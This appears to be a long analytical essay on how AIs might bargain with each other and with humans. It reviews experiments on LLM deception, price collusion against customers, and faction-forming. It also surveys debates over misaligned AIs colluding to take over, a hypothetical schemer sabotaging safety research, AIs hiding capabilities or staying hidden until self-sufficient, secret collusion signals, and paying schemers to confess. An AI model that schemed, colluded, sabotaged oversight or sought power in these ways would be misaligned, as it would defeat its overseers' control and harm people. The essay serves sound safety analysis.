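In theory, agents that can read each other's code can cooperate safely. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested how well language models understand such code. The researchers collected 239 programs that play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. From the code alone, each model had to predict whether a program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. To keep models from relying on hints in the text, the researchers deleted the comments and, in the hardest version, replaced every name with a meaningless string.

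The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when only some of the names were hidden and 84 per cent of the time on the hardest version. Weaker models did much better when they reasoned in writing first, with Mistral Small rising from 40 to 80 per cent on the original code. Programs that make random choices were harder to predict.

These scores would be too low for a merger, where A needed to be about 96 per cent sure of each of four conditions. An agent could also do better on most of these programs by running them for ten rounds, which is how the researchers found the right answers.

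In a second experiment, copies of the model Kimi-K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Each pair played ten matches of ten rounds, and between matches each agent could study its opponent's last program and rewrite its own. Some agents were told only to maximise their score, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive whenever it helped. The deceptive agents did not score much higher than their opponents, and the honest ones lost only a moderate number of points to the others.

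The agents' programs mostly stopped reading the opponent's code after the first match and responded to its past moves instead. In the prisoner's dilemma they settled on variants of tit for tat, which copies the opponent's previous move. So the cooperation probably came more from repeated play than from being able to read each other's code. A merger lacks that repetition because it happens only once, and neither side can retaliate after handing over its factories.

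The agents' code gave some clues to the instructions they had been given. Agents told to deceive tried to exploit weaknesses in the opponent's last program more often than the others did, and only they regularly wrote programs that seemed designed to mislead. The honest agents mostly wrote defences. But these patterns are averages over many programs, and each program committed its author for only one match, after which the author could write a different one.

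### Contracts that agents negotiate for themselves

In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) gave agents a way to make binding agreements. Two copies of the same model cross a board of red and blue squares. One has red chips and the other has blue, and entering a square uses up a chip of its colour. A player who reaches the far corner earns 20 points, plus 5 for each chip left. Players can promise to cover each other's moves with their own chips, but the basic game does not enforce these promises. Across six models, players failed to cover 32 per cent of the moves they had promised to cover, either because they refused or because they had run out of chips. The failure rate ranged from 1 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 per cent for Qwen-3-30B.

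In another version, the players could first negotiate a contract listing the squares that each would pay for. A separate model turned their agreement into structured data, and once both players had accepted it, the game made the payments automatically. The average joint score rose from 77 to 89 per cent of the maximum. On boards where neither player could finish alone, both finished in 79 per cent of games, compared with 61 per cent without a contract.

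Agents did worse with contracts left in ordinary language than with no contract. A judge model decided at each move whether the agreement covered it, and both players finished in only 46 per cent of games. The agents often cited the contract as a reason not to trade further, even though they still needed to.

On half of the boards, one player was stronger because it could finish alone and the other could not. For example, the stronger player might earn 70 points by taking the shortest route alone. If it pays for one of the weaker player's moves and asks for nothing back, its score falls to 65 and the weaker player's can rise from 0 to 75. If the players could transfer points freely, Nash's rule would split the joint gain of 70 points equally. In the experiment, the automatic contracts raised the weaker player's average score by 68 per cent, while the stronger player's did not change significantly.

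This seems to contradict the premise that shares follow power, but Wyse and colleagues suggest that the models may have missed better deals because they had to plan a new route and a contract at the same time. When the agents bargained over points instead of squares, their deals were less equal. On 39 per cent of the unequal boards, only one player was promised anything. Stronger players who made take-it-or-leave-it offers came out 7.4 points ahead on average.

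The experiment shows that current models can make good use of a contract when something else enforces it. Rival AIs with no authority above them would have to build the enforcer themselves. They would also bargain with a different AI, whereas each model in the experiment faced a copy of itself.

### Unclaimed gains and deception

Even where a deal is possible, agents may fail to find the best one. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared language models with 216 people in a trading game played with only partial information. The models captured 62 per cent of the possible gains and the people 59 per cent. Some loss is unavoidable in such a game because players who reveal what they want may get a worse price. But the models fell far short of the waste-free settlement that Clifton thinks more transparent AIs could reach.

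*Cooperate to Compete* (2026) tested agents in a game of conquest where players can negotiate with their rivals and attack them. Judging by the agents' private reasoning, the standard agents sent a deceptive message in 20 per cent of their negotiations, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 31 per cent. Bargaining between current models therefore has one of the problems that Fearon blamed for war between states.

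### Voting a third party out

*Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) is the closest test of the argument about exclusion. GPT-4.1 played three representatives, each told to get the best result for its own group. One representative put a plan to a vote, and if the plan failed, every group received a fallback payoff. In 12 of the games the groups' interests conflicted, but exactly one plan on each list would have made all three better off.

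Under majority rule, 15 of 24 plans passed, and each left at least one group with less than its fallback. When all three groups had to agree, only two plans passed, and both helped everyone. As theory predicts, groups did badly when the others could outvote them. A veto protected them from losses but rarely brought them the share of the surplus that theory predicts.

A later experiment with Qwen3-Next-80B shows how the surplus was lost. In one game, the payoffs were as follows.

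| Plan | Group making the offer | Group asking for a compromise | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 |
| Requested compromise | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| Another compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 |
| Plan actually offered | 77 | 33 | 71 |

The requested compromise is the Nash solution because it has the largest product of gains. A selfish representative who makes the only offer should choose the other compromise and collect 57 points. The representative instead offered the plan worth 77 points, the group that stood to lose voted no, and everyone received the fallback.

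Plans that helped everyone passed in only 6 of 60 such games. The number rose to 31 of 60 when the representative making the offer also saw how many groups each plan would benefit. Random choice would be expected to yield about 30, since two of the four plans helped everyone. Across both sets of games, voters approved all 37 plans that helped everyone, and the group facing a loss rejected all 83 plans that would have harmed it.

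More capable AIs would presumably see that an offer that will be vetoed is worthless, which would make a veto more valuable to its holder. But the same model played all three parts, and the representatives could not make a second offer. With another round of bargaining, even these models might have found a compromise.

Researchers have studied coalition formation less than two-party bargaining. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) counts an agent as leaving its coalition if the agent says it prefers another group. The agent gives up nothing by saying so, which makes this weaker evidence than if it had sacrificed something to change sides.

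### Labels and factions

In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), players in groups of three carried the label "Human" or "AI", and two of them could make a deal without the third. When players labelled Human faced one opponent of each kind, they made 62.9 per cent of their two-player deals with the opponent labelled Human. In the same position, players labelled AI made 52.8 per cent of theirs with the opponent labelled Human, which is compatible with no preference. In this game, players labelled AI were more likely to be left out, and they did not respond by favouring each other.

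Labels had a stronger effect in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026). The researchers put 9 to 25 agents, from as many as five model families, into groups that had to elect a leader or vote members out until only a few remained. Each group succeeded or failed together, so no agent gained by supporting its own family.

Agents formed factions along family lines in all 24 experiments with visible family names and in none of the 12 without them. When the researchers shuffled the names, the factions followed the false names, and arbitrary colours had the same effect. Visible labels also reduced the groups' success rate from 96 to 81 per cent.

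If an arbitrary colour can divide AI agents from one another, a label might also divide AIs from humans. No humans took part, though, so this wasn't tested. Labels that made AIs more loyal to their own model family would make it harder for all AIs to form a coalition against humans.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that large numbers of OpenAI agents had coordinated without authorisation in July. Del Giudice and colleagues cite the incident as a reason to study such groups. All the agents came from one developer, so this was not a bargain between rivals.

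### Price-fixing against customers

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes earlier experiments by Fish and colleagues in which pricing agents based on language models cooperated to keep prices high, at their customers' expense, without any instruction to collude. The agents often wrote that they wanted to avoid a price war. Small changes in their prompts could substantially change how far prices rose.

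Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, examined what happens when the sellers differ. Their agents, based on DeepSeek-R1, repeatedly set prices without communicating. A patient agent was instructed to maximise profit over a long period, while a short-sighted one pursued only immediate profit.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
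| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| One patient agent and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| One agent with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One larger model and one smaller model | 21% |

High prices depended on the sellers having similar time horizons and information. They also largely disappeared when a language model faced a simpler learning program, which could not interpret its signals. Rival AIs built by different developers might differ in all these ways. The number of sellers has a less consistent effect. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), five firms run by GPT-4 chose how much to produce instead of setting prices, and average prices were still 12 to 32 per cent above the competitive level.

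Models still cooperated almost as well when they differed in size, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. This is some evidence against Culp's view that unequal AIs could not cooperate. But the larger model had only a little over twice as many parameters, a much smaller gap than Culp had in mind. The smaller model also only had to watch prices, while a weaker AI considering a merger would have to trust a successor it could not understand.

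In these markets, a formula simulated customers by calculating sales from prices. The simulated customers could not bargain, organise a boycott or complain to a regulator, so the experiments show how AIs might exploit outsiders who cannot do these things.

### A shared preference for AI-written text

AIs might also disadvantage humans without any agreement to do so. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) gave five language models pairs of descriptions of the same product, scientific paper or film, one written by a person and the other by a language model. The models had to recommend one of the two items. The researchers showed each pair in both orders because some models tended to choose whichever item came first.

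When GPT-4 wrote the AI version, the models chose it for 89 per cent of products, 78 per cent of papers and 70 per cent of films. Human raters, who did not know which texts came from an AI, chose it 36, 61 and 58 per cent of the time, respectively. The human comparison is weak because there were only 13 raters. With texts by the older GPT-3.5, the gap between models and people disappeared for films but remained for products and papers.

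*Reply to Yu et al.* (Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) defines the bias as the amount by which the models' preference for AI text exceeds people's. The researchers accept that the models might be responding to the style of the text rather than to who wrote it. If so, a person could avoid the disadvantage by having a language model write the description, although they point out that this would amount to a charge for taking part.

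Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the data to test whether each model also favoured its own writing. The estimated extra preference was 1.9 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero, and the analysis would almost certainly have detected an effect of 5 points. The models therefore shared a preference for AI-written text rather than each favouring its own. This shared preference could disadvantage humans even if rival AIs never struck a deal, but it concerns how someone presents an offer, not whether AIs would leave humans out when dividing resources.

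### Experiments that would test the rest of the argument

None of these experiments tested whether AIs have stable goals that conflict, whether they would settle over resources they really needed, or whether they could verify a merger. No experiment let a coalition of AIs take something humans already had.

Researchers could test for stable goals by training two models from different developers to pursue different goals, rather than assigning the goals in a prompt. They would check whether each model kept its goal when questions were reworded, during long tasks, and when it was told directly to abandon the goal. They would repeat these checks after the models negotiated. If a few paragraphs of argument from the other side could change a model's goal, the two would have little lasting conflict to settle, and there would be little reason to expect a deal to last.

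The same two models, A and B, could then bargain over 100 hours of computing time that each needed for its own work. Either could start a contest that would destroy 20 hours and give the remaining 80 to A with probability 0.6 and to B otherwise. If the models are indifferent to risk and behave as Fearon's theory predicts, they should agree to give A between 48 and 68 hours. If they shared 100 hours every day and A's chance of winning was about to rise to 0.9, a patient B should start the contest immediately unless A could commit to how they would split later hours. Having the models play the same game for points would show whether real stakes change their behaviour.

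To merge, the two models would jointly choose the training data and rewards for a successor that would receive all 100 hours. In half of the trials, the researchers would secretly help B rig the successor so that A got nothing. A could inspect the successor before deciding whether to hand over its share. If an honest merger were worth 58 hours to A and a contest 48, A would have to catch about four in five rigged successors, without rejecting honest ones, for merging to be worth more than a contest. The researchers would also test the successors that A accepted in unfamiliar situations, to see whether they kept to the agreed compromise.

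Testing whether AIs would exclude humans from a bargain would require a human participant with money at stake. Suppose the human starts with $10, and two AIs can either agree to divide another $100 or enter a contest worth $48 to A and $32 to B. If all three must sign the deal, the human should get $16.67 under Nash's rule. If the AIs can sign without the human, the human should keep only the original $10. If they can also take the human's money, AIs that do not care about the human should leave the human with nothing. Replacing the human with a third AI in some sessions would show whether the models treat humans differently from any other party they do not need.

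Developers train today's commercial models to be considerate towards people, so generosity from those models would be weak evidence of how AIs that are indifferent to humans would behave. Researchers would also need to run the test on models without that training.

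## What could give humans leverage

The AIs would give humans a share if they would lose more by leaving humans out than by including them. At present, AIs run on chips that people make, in data centres that people repair and supply with electricity. If all those people stopped work for good, the AIs would have nothing left to divide. Humans would therefore have a veto over any deal between the AIs, even if they would do badly in a war.

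### Chips, electricity and factories

Suppose robots improve until A and B could keep 70 of the 100 units in use without human help. The core then allows H at most 30 units, and this maximum falls further as robots take over more of the work. It would reach zero when, as Cotra (2026) describes in *Self-sufficient AI*, a population of AIs could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without humans. She considers this plausible within five to ten years. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, she explains that such AIs would have mines, factories and chip plants, with robots to operate them, and could keep themselves running and make repairs even if a plague killed everybody.

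Workers could lose their bargaining power well before that, because they compete with one another. Suppose A and B can do nothing without human workers, but either of two countries could supply all the workers they need. Neither country adds anything to a coalition that already includes the other, so both countries get nothing in the core. They would have to bargain as a single party to get a share.

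In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo suggested that superintelligent AIs might at first coach unskilled workers through construction jobs by phone. The AIs would still need human labor, but almost anyone could provide it. He also expects enormous pressure to build a robot economy, since whoever builds one first will gain unheard-of economic and military advantages. Humans may therefore give up this source of leverage to compete with each other.

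The workers' leverage also depends on what they threaten to do. An AI with a thousand-year plan would lose only half a per cent of it to a strike that set it back five years. Destroying the chips and power stations for good would end the plan, but people need power stations too, so that threat is harder to believe.

### Doing damage and surviving an attack

Humans whose work is no longer needed might still be able to do harm. In the earlier sabotage example, H could get at most 1 unit, because disarming it would take A and B only 1 unit. If H had better defences and disarming it took 5 units, H could get up to 5.

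Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued for such defences in a critique of *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo reposted the critique with his own comments as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025). Buterin doubts that a superintelligence could cleanly wipe out humanity with a biological weapon. He argues that if the strongest AI can turn forests and fields into factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters.

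Kokotajlo replied that good defences might prevent a sudden massacre but would not win a war. Even if France's power grid and computer networks could resist a superintelligent hacker, France would still have to defeat an army of robots and drones built by the world's two largest economies. This is a strong objection to relying on defence alone, but to bargain, France would only need to make conquest more damaging to the attackers than giving up the share it asked for.

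Another commenter, Abram Demski, pointed out that the defensive technology would come from AIs, and that in the scenario all the best AIs belong to one coalition. They could fail to invent whatever would stop them, or supply a poor version. Tom Davidson thought a company's staff might catch them doing this. The staff could ask the AI for its 50 most promising ideas for defence, ask human experts for their own 50, and treat a good idea missing from the AI's list as evidence that it was holding back. They could then train the AI not to do so.

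Kokotajlo doubted that people would agree on what the evidence meant. He compared the staff to today's public, which does not want OpenAI to gather unaccountable power but cannot tell whether the company is behaving reasonably or badly. Lukas Finnveden thought pressure could work if nearly the whole company distrusted the AI, much as pressure from the government and most of civil society would work on OpenAI. Kokotajlo accepted this, but he had been imagining a company where the leaders trusted their AI and only a few employees were worried.

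Humans might keep some military leverage for longer by dividing their forces among AIs from several companies. Finnveden liked the idea but noted that the AIs might all be misaligned and collude. Kokotajlo expected the United States not to try it, because it would slow the race with China and the leading AI would lobby against it. Ajeya Cotra describes a later stage, well after AIs first become self-sufficient, when every country relies entirely on an automated military. AIs could then easily take over the world if they wanted to, and there would be almost no damage humans could still threaten to do.

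### Rewarding an AI that exposes the others

AIs that plan to overthrow humans need secrecy, and a single informer could expose the plan. If 20 AIs are conspiring and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of accepting what humans offer for information, the chance that at least one accepts is 88 per cent. But the AIs' choices may not be independent. Demski noted that even hundreds of AI companies would use similar methods and data, and AIs that reason alike might all refuse.

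The longest exchange under Kokotajlo's post was about whether such offers could work. Finnveden had written that several misaligned superintelligences, with no aligned one to oppose them, would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and "divide the spoils". A commenter called GideonF suggested that one of three such AIs might do better by siding with humans. Humans could offer it, say, 80 per cent of all reachable resources if it used humanity's resources to defeat the other two, whereas a three-way split would give it only a third.

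If the war destroyed a fifth of the resources, this AI would get 64 units by winning. It would need a better than 52 per cent chance of winning to prefer war to a guaranteed 33 units. The other two AIs could also raise its share to keep it in the bargain. The humans' offer would then improve that AI's terms and bring humans nothing, as in the earlier example of courted support.

Thane Ruthenis replied that humans could not make a real deal with a superintelligence because they could not check or enforce it. Ruthenis argued that the AI would betray them once they stopped being useful, and that if they asked it for tools to verify the deal, it would supply ones that exploited flaws in their proof-checking software or their own minds. Finnveden was less certain, but thought humans were unlikely to make a credible offer of a large fraction of the future.

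In another part of the discussion, Davidson asked directly why AIs would "collude with each other rather than with some human group". He gave several reasons to think that humans could compete for an AI's cooperation:

- Humans can state their offers openly, while the AIs have to conspire in secret. At best, AIs would be as good at communicating with each other as with humans.
- Humans can make promises through legal institutions that they intend to keep. AIs planning a takeover are preparing to break the law and lie, which makes their promises to each other less believable. Davidson compared them to revolutionaries who turn on one another after victory.
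- An AI with quickly diminishing returns to resources would not need a large share of the future.

Finnveden favoured making offers to AIs but did not expect them to prevent a takeover reliably. Even if humans could avoid a takeover by credibly offering AIs a large percentage of future resources, he thought it less than 50 per cent likely that humans would make such an offer. AIs might also mishandle their own deals, but people would keep making them smarter until they no longer did. He also expected the AIs to rely less on promises than Davidson assumed, because they could arrange for each to keep some bargaining power after the takeover.

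Finnveden and Davidson also disagreed about whether humans could tell which AI was lying. In debate, one proposed method, two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge. Finnveden expected this to fail once AIs were capable enough, because they would know things the judge could not check and could make arguments too tangled for the judge to find the flaw. Davidson thought an AI informer might have simpler evidence, such as proof that another AI had tried to copy itself out of the company's computers. Conspiring AIs could avoid leaving such evidence, but this would limit the plans open to them.

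Davidson conceded that superintelligent AIs would eventually become good at making deals and that humans might not, but he added that a credible offer needs only a few people, not all of humanity. Finnveden replied that a few people could not give AIs legal rights that would be hard to reverse, or weapons for punishing a broken promise. Those would probably require a government, though an AI that wanted little might be content with a large bitcoin wallet.

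Much of the disagreement therefore depends on what the AIs want. Suppose five AIs plan a takeover that has a 50 per cent chance of success and would give each of them 20 of the 100 units. An AI whose utility is proportional to its resources expects 10 units from the takeover. If it thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that humans will keep their word, they must promise it more than 20 units to inform on the others. An AI that has no use for more than 1 unit will inform for a promise of 1, if it thinks humans are more likely to keep their word than the takeover is to succeed.

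The promise can also be smaller if the takeover is unlikely to work. With a 1 per cent chance of success, even the first AI expects only 0.2 units, and a promise of just over 0.4 would be enough. Davidson's argument is strongest for AIs that are weak or easily satisfied, while Finnveden's is strongest for powerful AIs that want as much as they can get.

### Settlements that shifting power would undo

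If humans and an AI reached a settlement, both would have to keep to it as the AI grew stronger. Goldstein examines this problem for AIs roughly as powerful as humanity. The paper sets aside much stronger AIs because they would have no need to bargain with humans.

Some of the things humans and AIs are most likely to negotiate over would change which side is stronger. Humans would want to be able to switch the AIs off, and the AIs would want to improve themselves. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, since allowing a little of it shifts power a little. An off-switch raises the same difficulty. Suppose the two sides are dividing 100 units, a war would destroy a fifth of them, and humans have a 0.5 chance of winning while they control the switch and a 0.1 chance without it. With the switch, humans can insist on at least 40 units, because that is what they would expect to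 get from a war. The AI might promise them 50 to give up the switch, but afterwards it could insist on 72 for itself and leave them no more than 28.

Goldstein also expects many people to assume that AIs will always be obedient tools. Leaders who think this put their chance of victory at 100% and see no reason to negotiate. This is another reason to doubt, as Finnveden does, that humans would make the offers.

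War between humans and AIs might also be harder to limit than war between states. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies often hold back at *focal points*, limits that stand out so clearly that each side expects the other to respect them. Examples include a shoreline and the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons. In Goldstein's example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if both escalate. If only one escalates, it gets 0.3 and the other gets nothing. Each side should therefore hold back only if it is more than 50 per cent sure that the other will.

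The two sides may find it difficult to become that confident unless each has something similar to protect. States spare each other's cities partly because they have cities of their own, but AIs may have no civilians, cities or territory. Their data centres may be in human cities, where humans could not attack them without killing their own people. Two rival AIs, however, would both have data centres, chips and copies of themselves to protect. Goldstein does not discuss bargains between AIs, but the reasoning implies that they would find mutual limits more easily with each other than with humans.

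Goldstein proposes creating the symmetries that humans and AIs lack. Humans could give AIs a territory such as Antarctica, or publish a list that pairs each human city with a computer cluster they would destroy in return for an attack on that city. They could also cap how fast AI abilities grow. They could build many kinds of AI that think in very different ways, and tie each to a particular country, to make it harder for AIs to act together. Goldstein cites Schelling's example of a man with six bullets who is safe from a mob of twenty as long as they cannot coordinate. These measures may conflict, however, because a territory would give AIs a border to respect but also a place to meet and build up their strength.

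### Paying early AIs to disclose what they know

An AI that has almost no chance of taking over needs to be offered less in a deal and has less power to break its word. In Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris (2025) propose making deals with such AIs first. A *schemer* is a misaligned AI that works against its makers while pretending to cooperate.

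One hypothetical scenario begins in March 2028 with CoCo-Q, an AI that can do all of a company's software engineering. It would like to seize power but knows it would fail, so it mostly does its job and occasionally sabotages safety research where nobody is likely to notice. Its developer never finds out. In December the developer deploys CoCo-R, which can do all AI research and is also misaligned, and an AI takeover eventually follows. The developer might have learned of the danger in time if it had made a deal with CoCo-Q.

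CoCo-Q would have good reason to accept. Redwood Research defines an early AI as one with no more than about a 1 per cent chance of gaining significant control of the future, and newer models will soon replace it. Such an AI could help a successor take over and hope for a reward, which Redwood Research compares to betraying a besieged city in the hope that the conquering army will be grateful. But the successor might want something quite different, and it cannot promise anything because it does not yet exist, whereas humans can negotiate now.

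The money would go to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. The AI could spend some of it once its makers had partly confirmed that it was cooperating. Most would stay invested until the world was stable and people had better tools to check whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. *Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* likewise recommends promising compensation now and paying later, when it will be extremely easy to check what the AI did and extremely cheap to be generous.

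In return, the AI would demonstrate its misalignment, stop sabotaging research, and report security holes. It would also reveal any secret signals that AIs could use to recognise each other and collude. These signals are the most relevant to a coalition, because humans could use them to catch AIs that had made no deal with humans.

Even starting to negotiate is dangerous for an AI. A commenter on Finnveden's *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* noted that humans could wipe the AI's memory and run the conversation again, so they would learn everything it was willing to reveal while it remembered nothing. Pan's *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* (2026) suggests telling every AI, aligned or not, to bargain as if it were misaligned. Its makers would then learn nothing from the talks unless it accepted a deal.

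Payment could also attract AIs with nothing to disclose. Redwood Research warns that a harmless AI might claim to be a schemer for no particular reason, so payment should probably depend on whether the AI was scheming and able to help. A commenter on *Making deals with early schemers* proposed paying something for a confession and more for compelling evidence.

Pan compares three things humans might buy. The values are rough guesses at how good each would be to have, ignoring how hard it would be to get.

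| What humans buy | When they could check it | How consistently the AI must behave | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of misalignment | Usually at once | In one conversation | Medium |
| Useful work, such as safety research | Sometimes only years later | Often across many copies and tasks | Medium to high |
| A promise not to take over | Probably only in retrospect | In nearly every copy, for a long time | Low to medium |

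Evidence is the easiest thing for humans to get from an AI in a deal, because it does not depend on trusting the AI. Pan says in Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* that an AI only has to act as though it can make deals, whether or not it has inner experience.

The AI still has to trust the humans, who could train it on false documents or fake the whole negotiation. Pan hopes that an AI doing research inside an AI company would know enough about such tricks to judge how hard they are to carry out. It would still have reason to fear that humans would take its money back, since it has no legal standing to stop them. Pan therefore prefers quick, irreversible payments to promises about the distant future. Such payments are more useful with AIs that want something modest soon than with AIs that want galaxies.

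Companies may not have the authority to promise galaxies to AIs. A commenter on Finnveden's notes worried that such promises would damage human credibility, because no company can be sure it will have the power to keep them. A commenter on Pan's post expected governments to strongly disapprove of private negotiations with AIs known to be misaligned.

There may also be little time to make a deal. If AI improves very quickly, developers could go almost directly from controlling an AI so well that they need no deal to facing one that $100 billion could not buy off. Pan puts the chance of a large and clearly recognisable range of acceptable deals at less than 80 per cent. None of these proposals tests whether a real schemer would accept a deal. Redwood Research suggests experimenting on models that researchers have trained to hide their abilities, and keeping any promises made to them.

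### An AI that negotiates for humans

The other sources of leverage shrink as AIs improve, but an AI loyal to humans could improve along with its rivals. It would own or control resources, so it would not be a null player, and the other AIs would have to fight it or give it a share. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, such an AI secures a quarter of space for the United States and its allies.

A loyal AI would have to stay close to the leaders to give humans much leverage. Suppose AI power doubles every three months, and each side's chance of winning a war is proportional to its power. A loyal AI six months behind its rival would have a quarter of the rival's power and a 20 per cent chance of winning. If the prize were 100 units and war destroyed a fifth of it, the loyal AI could expect 16 units from fighting, so it could reject any deal that offered less. If it were a year behind, that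 minimum would fall to 4.7 units.

Kokotajlo thinks a lag of six months might be fatal, because the stronger AI could find a strategy its rival had not thought of or sabotage the rival's defences. He expects making an AI trustworthy to set a company back by more than three months. Davidson is less worried, because both a takeover and the defences against it would require physical construction that takes years. He sees this as a reason not to put all advanced AI development into a single project. If several companies keep competing, only one has to make an AI that serves humans.

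Buterin also wants individuals to have AIs on their own computers that are explicitly loyal to them. Kokotajlo replied that nobody in the race ending of *AI 2027* learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. Trusted weaker AIs might still help humans judge what stronger ones say, but in that story the only AIs close enough in ability to help are also misaligned. Eli Lifland, another commenter, thought being able to test an AI's loyalty by 2028 mattered more than being able to build a loyal AI of human ability. Without such a test, people might choose an AI negotiator that was working for the other side.

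### Before the leverage runs out

Humans would probably lose these forms of leverage at different times. Redwood Research guesses that a misaligned AI's prospects improve drastically once it can do all AI research, which happens in December 2028 in its fictional scenario. Cotra thinks AIs could plausibly become self-sufficient in five to ten years, between 2031 and 2036. The order matters more than the dates, because for some years people might still be able to switch everything off without knowing that they had a reason to. Misaligned AIs would do best to stay hidden until they no longer needed human workers.

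The best time to trade for information is while AIs are still too weak to take over, because it could help humans decide whether to use their remaining power. Humans could also use it to find and fix what went wrong in training, which would improve their chances of building a loyal AI.

An early AI's promise of good behaviour would be worth much less, because CoCo-Q cannot bind CoCo-R. Similarly, A's promise to reward humans would not hold after a merger unless the merged agent inherited it. But paying CoCo-Q could have a lasting effect. Its investments would be safe only if humans stayed in control, so it would have a reason to help them do so.

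Humans would have to secure a share in a later settlement while A and B still needed their consent. They could insist that any successor give human welfare a fixed weight, or that a jointly built enforcer protect a territory for them. If they wanted little, even a small weight could be enough. But before giving up their veto, they would need to know that the program included these terms, and they would probably have to rely on a loyal AI to check.

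Such an AI could outlast the other sources of leverage, provided it had its own chips, electricity and factories before humans lost control of everyone else's. Property rights might also last if the AIs had their own reasons to keep respecting them.

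## Whether shared law would protect humans

People who retire abroad do not expect the locals to share their values or to need their skills. They look for low prices and safety from theft. In *Prefer Law To Values*, Hanson argued that humans should think in the same way about a future in which AIs are vastly more capable than they are. His argument has four steps:

1. AIs with different goals will have disputes, and they will need law to keep the peace among themselves.
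2. The same law will cover humans.
3. Humans will already own property when the AIs overtake them.
4. The AIs' economy will be so rich that humans can live comfortably on the income from that property, even though nobody needs their work.

Hanson concluded that people should worry less about giving AIs the right values and more about preserving good law.

The fourth step is plausible. If humans kept 1 per cent of an economy that grew a thousandfold, they would have ten times as much as the whole world has today. Some things would stay scarce, though. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson accepts that richer neighbours can outbid people for sea views. He also mentions that when cars replaced horses, most horses could not earn enough to live on. Horses owned nothing, so humans would be in a better position if they owned farmland and power stations than if they had to rent them.

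The second step is harder to defend, and Hanson states it only as a condition. A and B could agree not to take each other's factories without agreeing to anything about H's. So Hanson needs to explain why AIs would include humans in their law when they could leave them out.

### The fear of being next

In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, Hanson explains why most people today don't agree to rob all retirees, or everybody over 100, although they could. The robbery would be hard to organise, and after one robbery a second would be easier, so everyone would have more to fear. The victims also live among everyone else, so they would hear of the plan early and could retaliate or suggest a different target.

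*Might law save us from uncaring AI* asks whether law could protect a minority among agents without compassion. It describes law as a promise by a very large group to side with whoever is under attack. The promise can hold even if nobody cares about the victims, because anyone who wants to turn the majority against a minority has to recruit in secret. Each recruit has reason to report the plot, since the majority may punish those who kept quiet about it.

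Suppose 20 AIs own 5 units each and humans own 10. If the AIs seize the humans' property and share it equally, each will have 5.5 units. But if the seizure creates more than about a 9 per cent chance that any given AI will later lose everything in the same way, each AI would do better to leave humans alone. If humans owned only 1 unit, a chance of about 1 per cent would be enough to deter the AIs, so this argument implies that humans are safer when they own less.

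The argument works only if there are many AIs. Three very powerful AIs could plan to seize human property far more easily than millions could. If there were only two, neither would learn anything about its own safety from robbing humans, because neither could recruit a majority against the other.

The protection also depends on the AIs believing that they could be the next victims. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* warns that an obvious line between humans and AIs could remove that belief. If the AIs robbed only humans, they might see this as a special case and expect the robbery to stop there. The line would also make the plot easier to organise, because each AI could guess, without asking, that the others would join in. The post therefore recommends a wide range of robots and human–robot mixtures, with trade and friendship between them and no separate legal systems. Hanson gave similar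 advice again in *Chalmers Reply #2*.

### Whether AIs would need law at all

Dai rejected the first step in a reply in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, arguing that merged AIs would not need law among themselves. He added that even if many humans survived in retirement, most of the future's potential value would probably still be lost.

Hanson answered in the discussion that the idea of AIs being vastly better at coordination seemed implausible on its face, and that he would stay sceptical until he heard good arguments. He had written elsewhere that agents whose values match perfectly can still coordinate badly. This puzzled Dai, who thought most coordination costs came from differences in values.

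Dai also made an argument that did not depend on merging. He said AI designers will eventually be able to explore a much wider range of minds than biological evolution could, and that competition will favour some of those minds because they will be far better at coordination than humans. Another commenter doubted that competition would favour them, since an agent can do even better by benefiting from others' cooperation and contributing nothing. Dai replied that he meant cooperation with some mechanism to make it mutual.

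Dai's argument is a good reason to expect better coordination at some point, but it does not show that the first powerful AIs will have it. Hanson is right that nobody has demonstrated such coordination. But even if AIs do not merge, that is not enough to support his own argument, because separate AIs could still keep the peace through a treaty that leaves humans out.

### What happened to Europe's weaker allies

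In the same discussion, Kokotajlo compared AIs to the European powers, which fought each other constantly yet divided much of the world between them more or less peacefully. He imagined a Native American who reasoned like Hanson and advised his people to register as a nation, sign treaties and rely on the European balance of power. That advice would have been disastrous. Kokotajlo thinks AIs could also compete furiously and still find a way to cut humans out.

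Plenty of evidence supports him. Several Native American nations fought for Britain in the American War of Independence. In the peace treaty of 1783, Britain gave up its claim to their lands south of the Great Lakes, and the treaty did not mention these nations. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, European governments agreed on rules for claiming African territory, and no African state took part.

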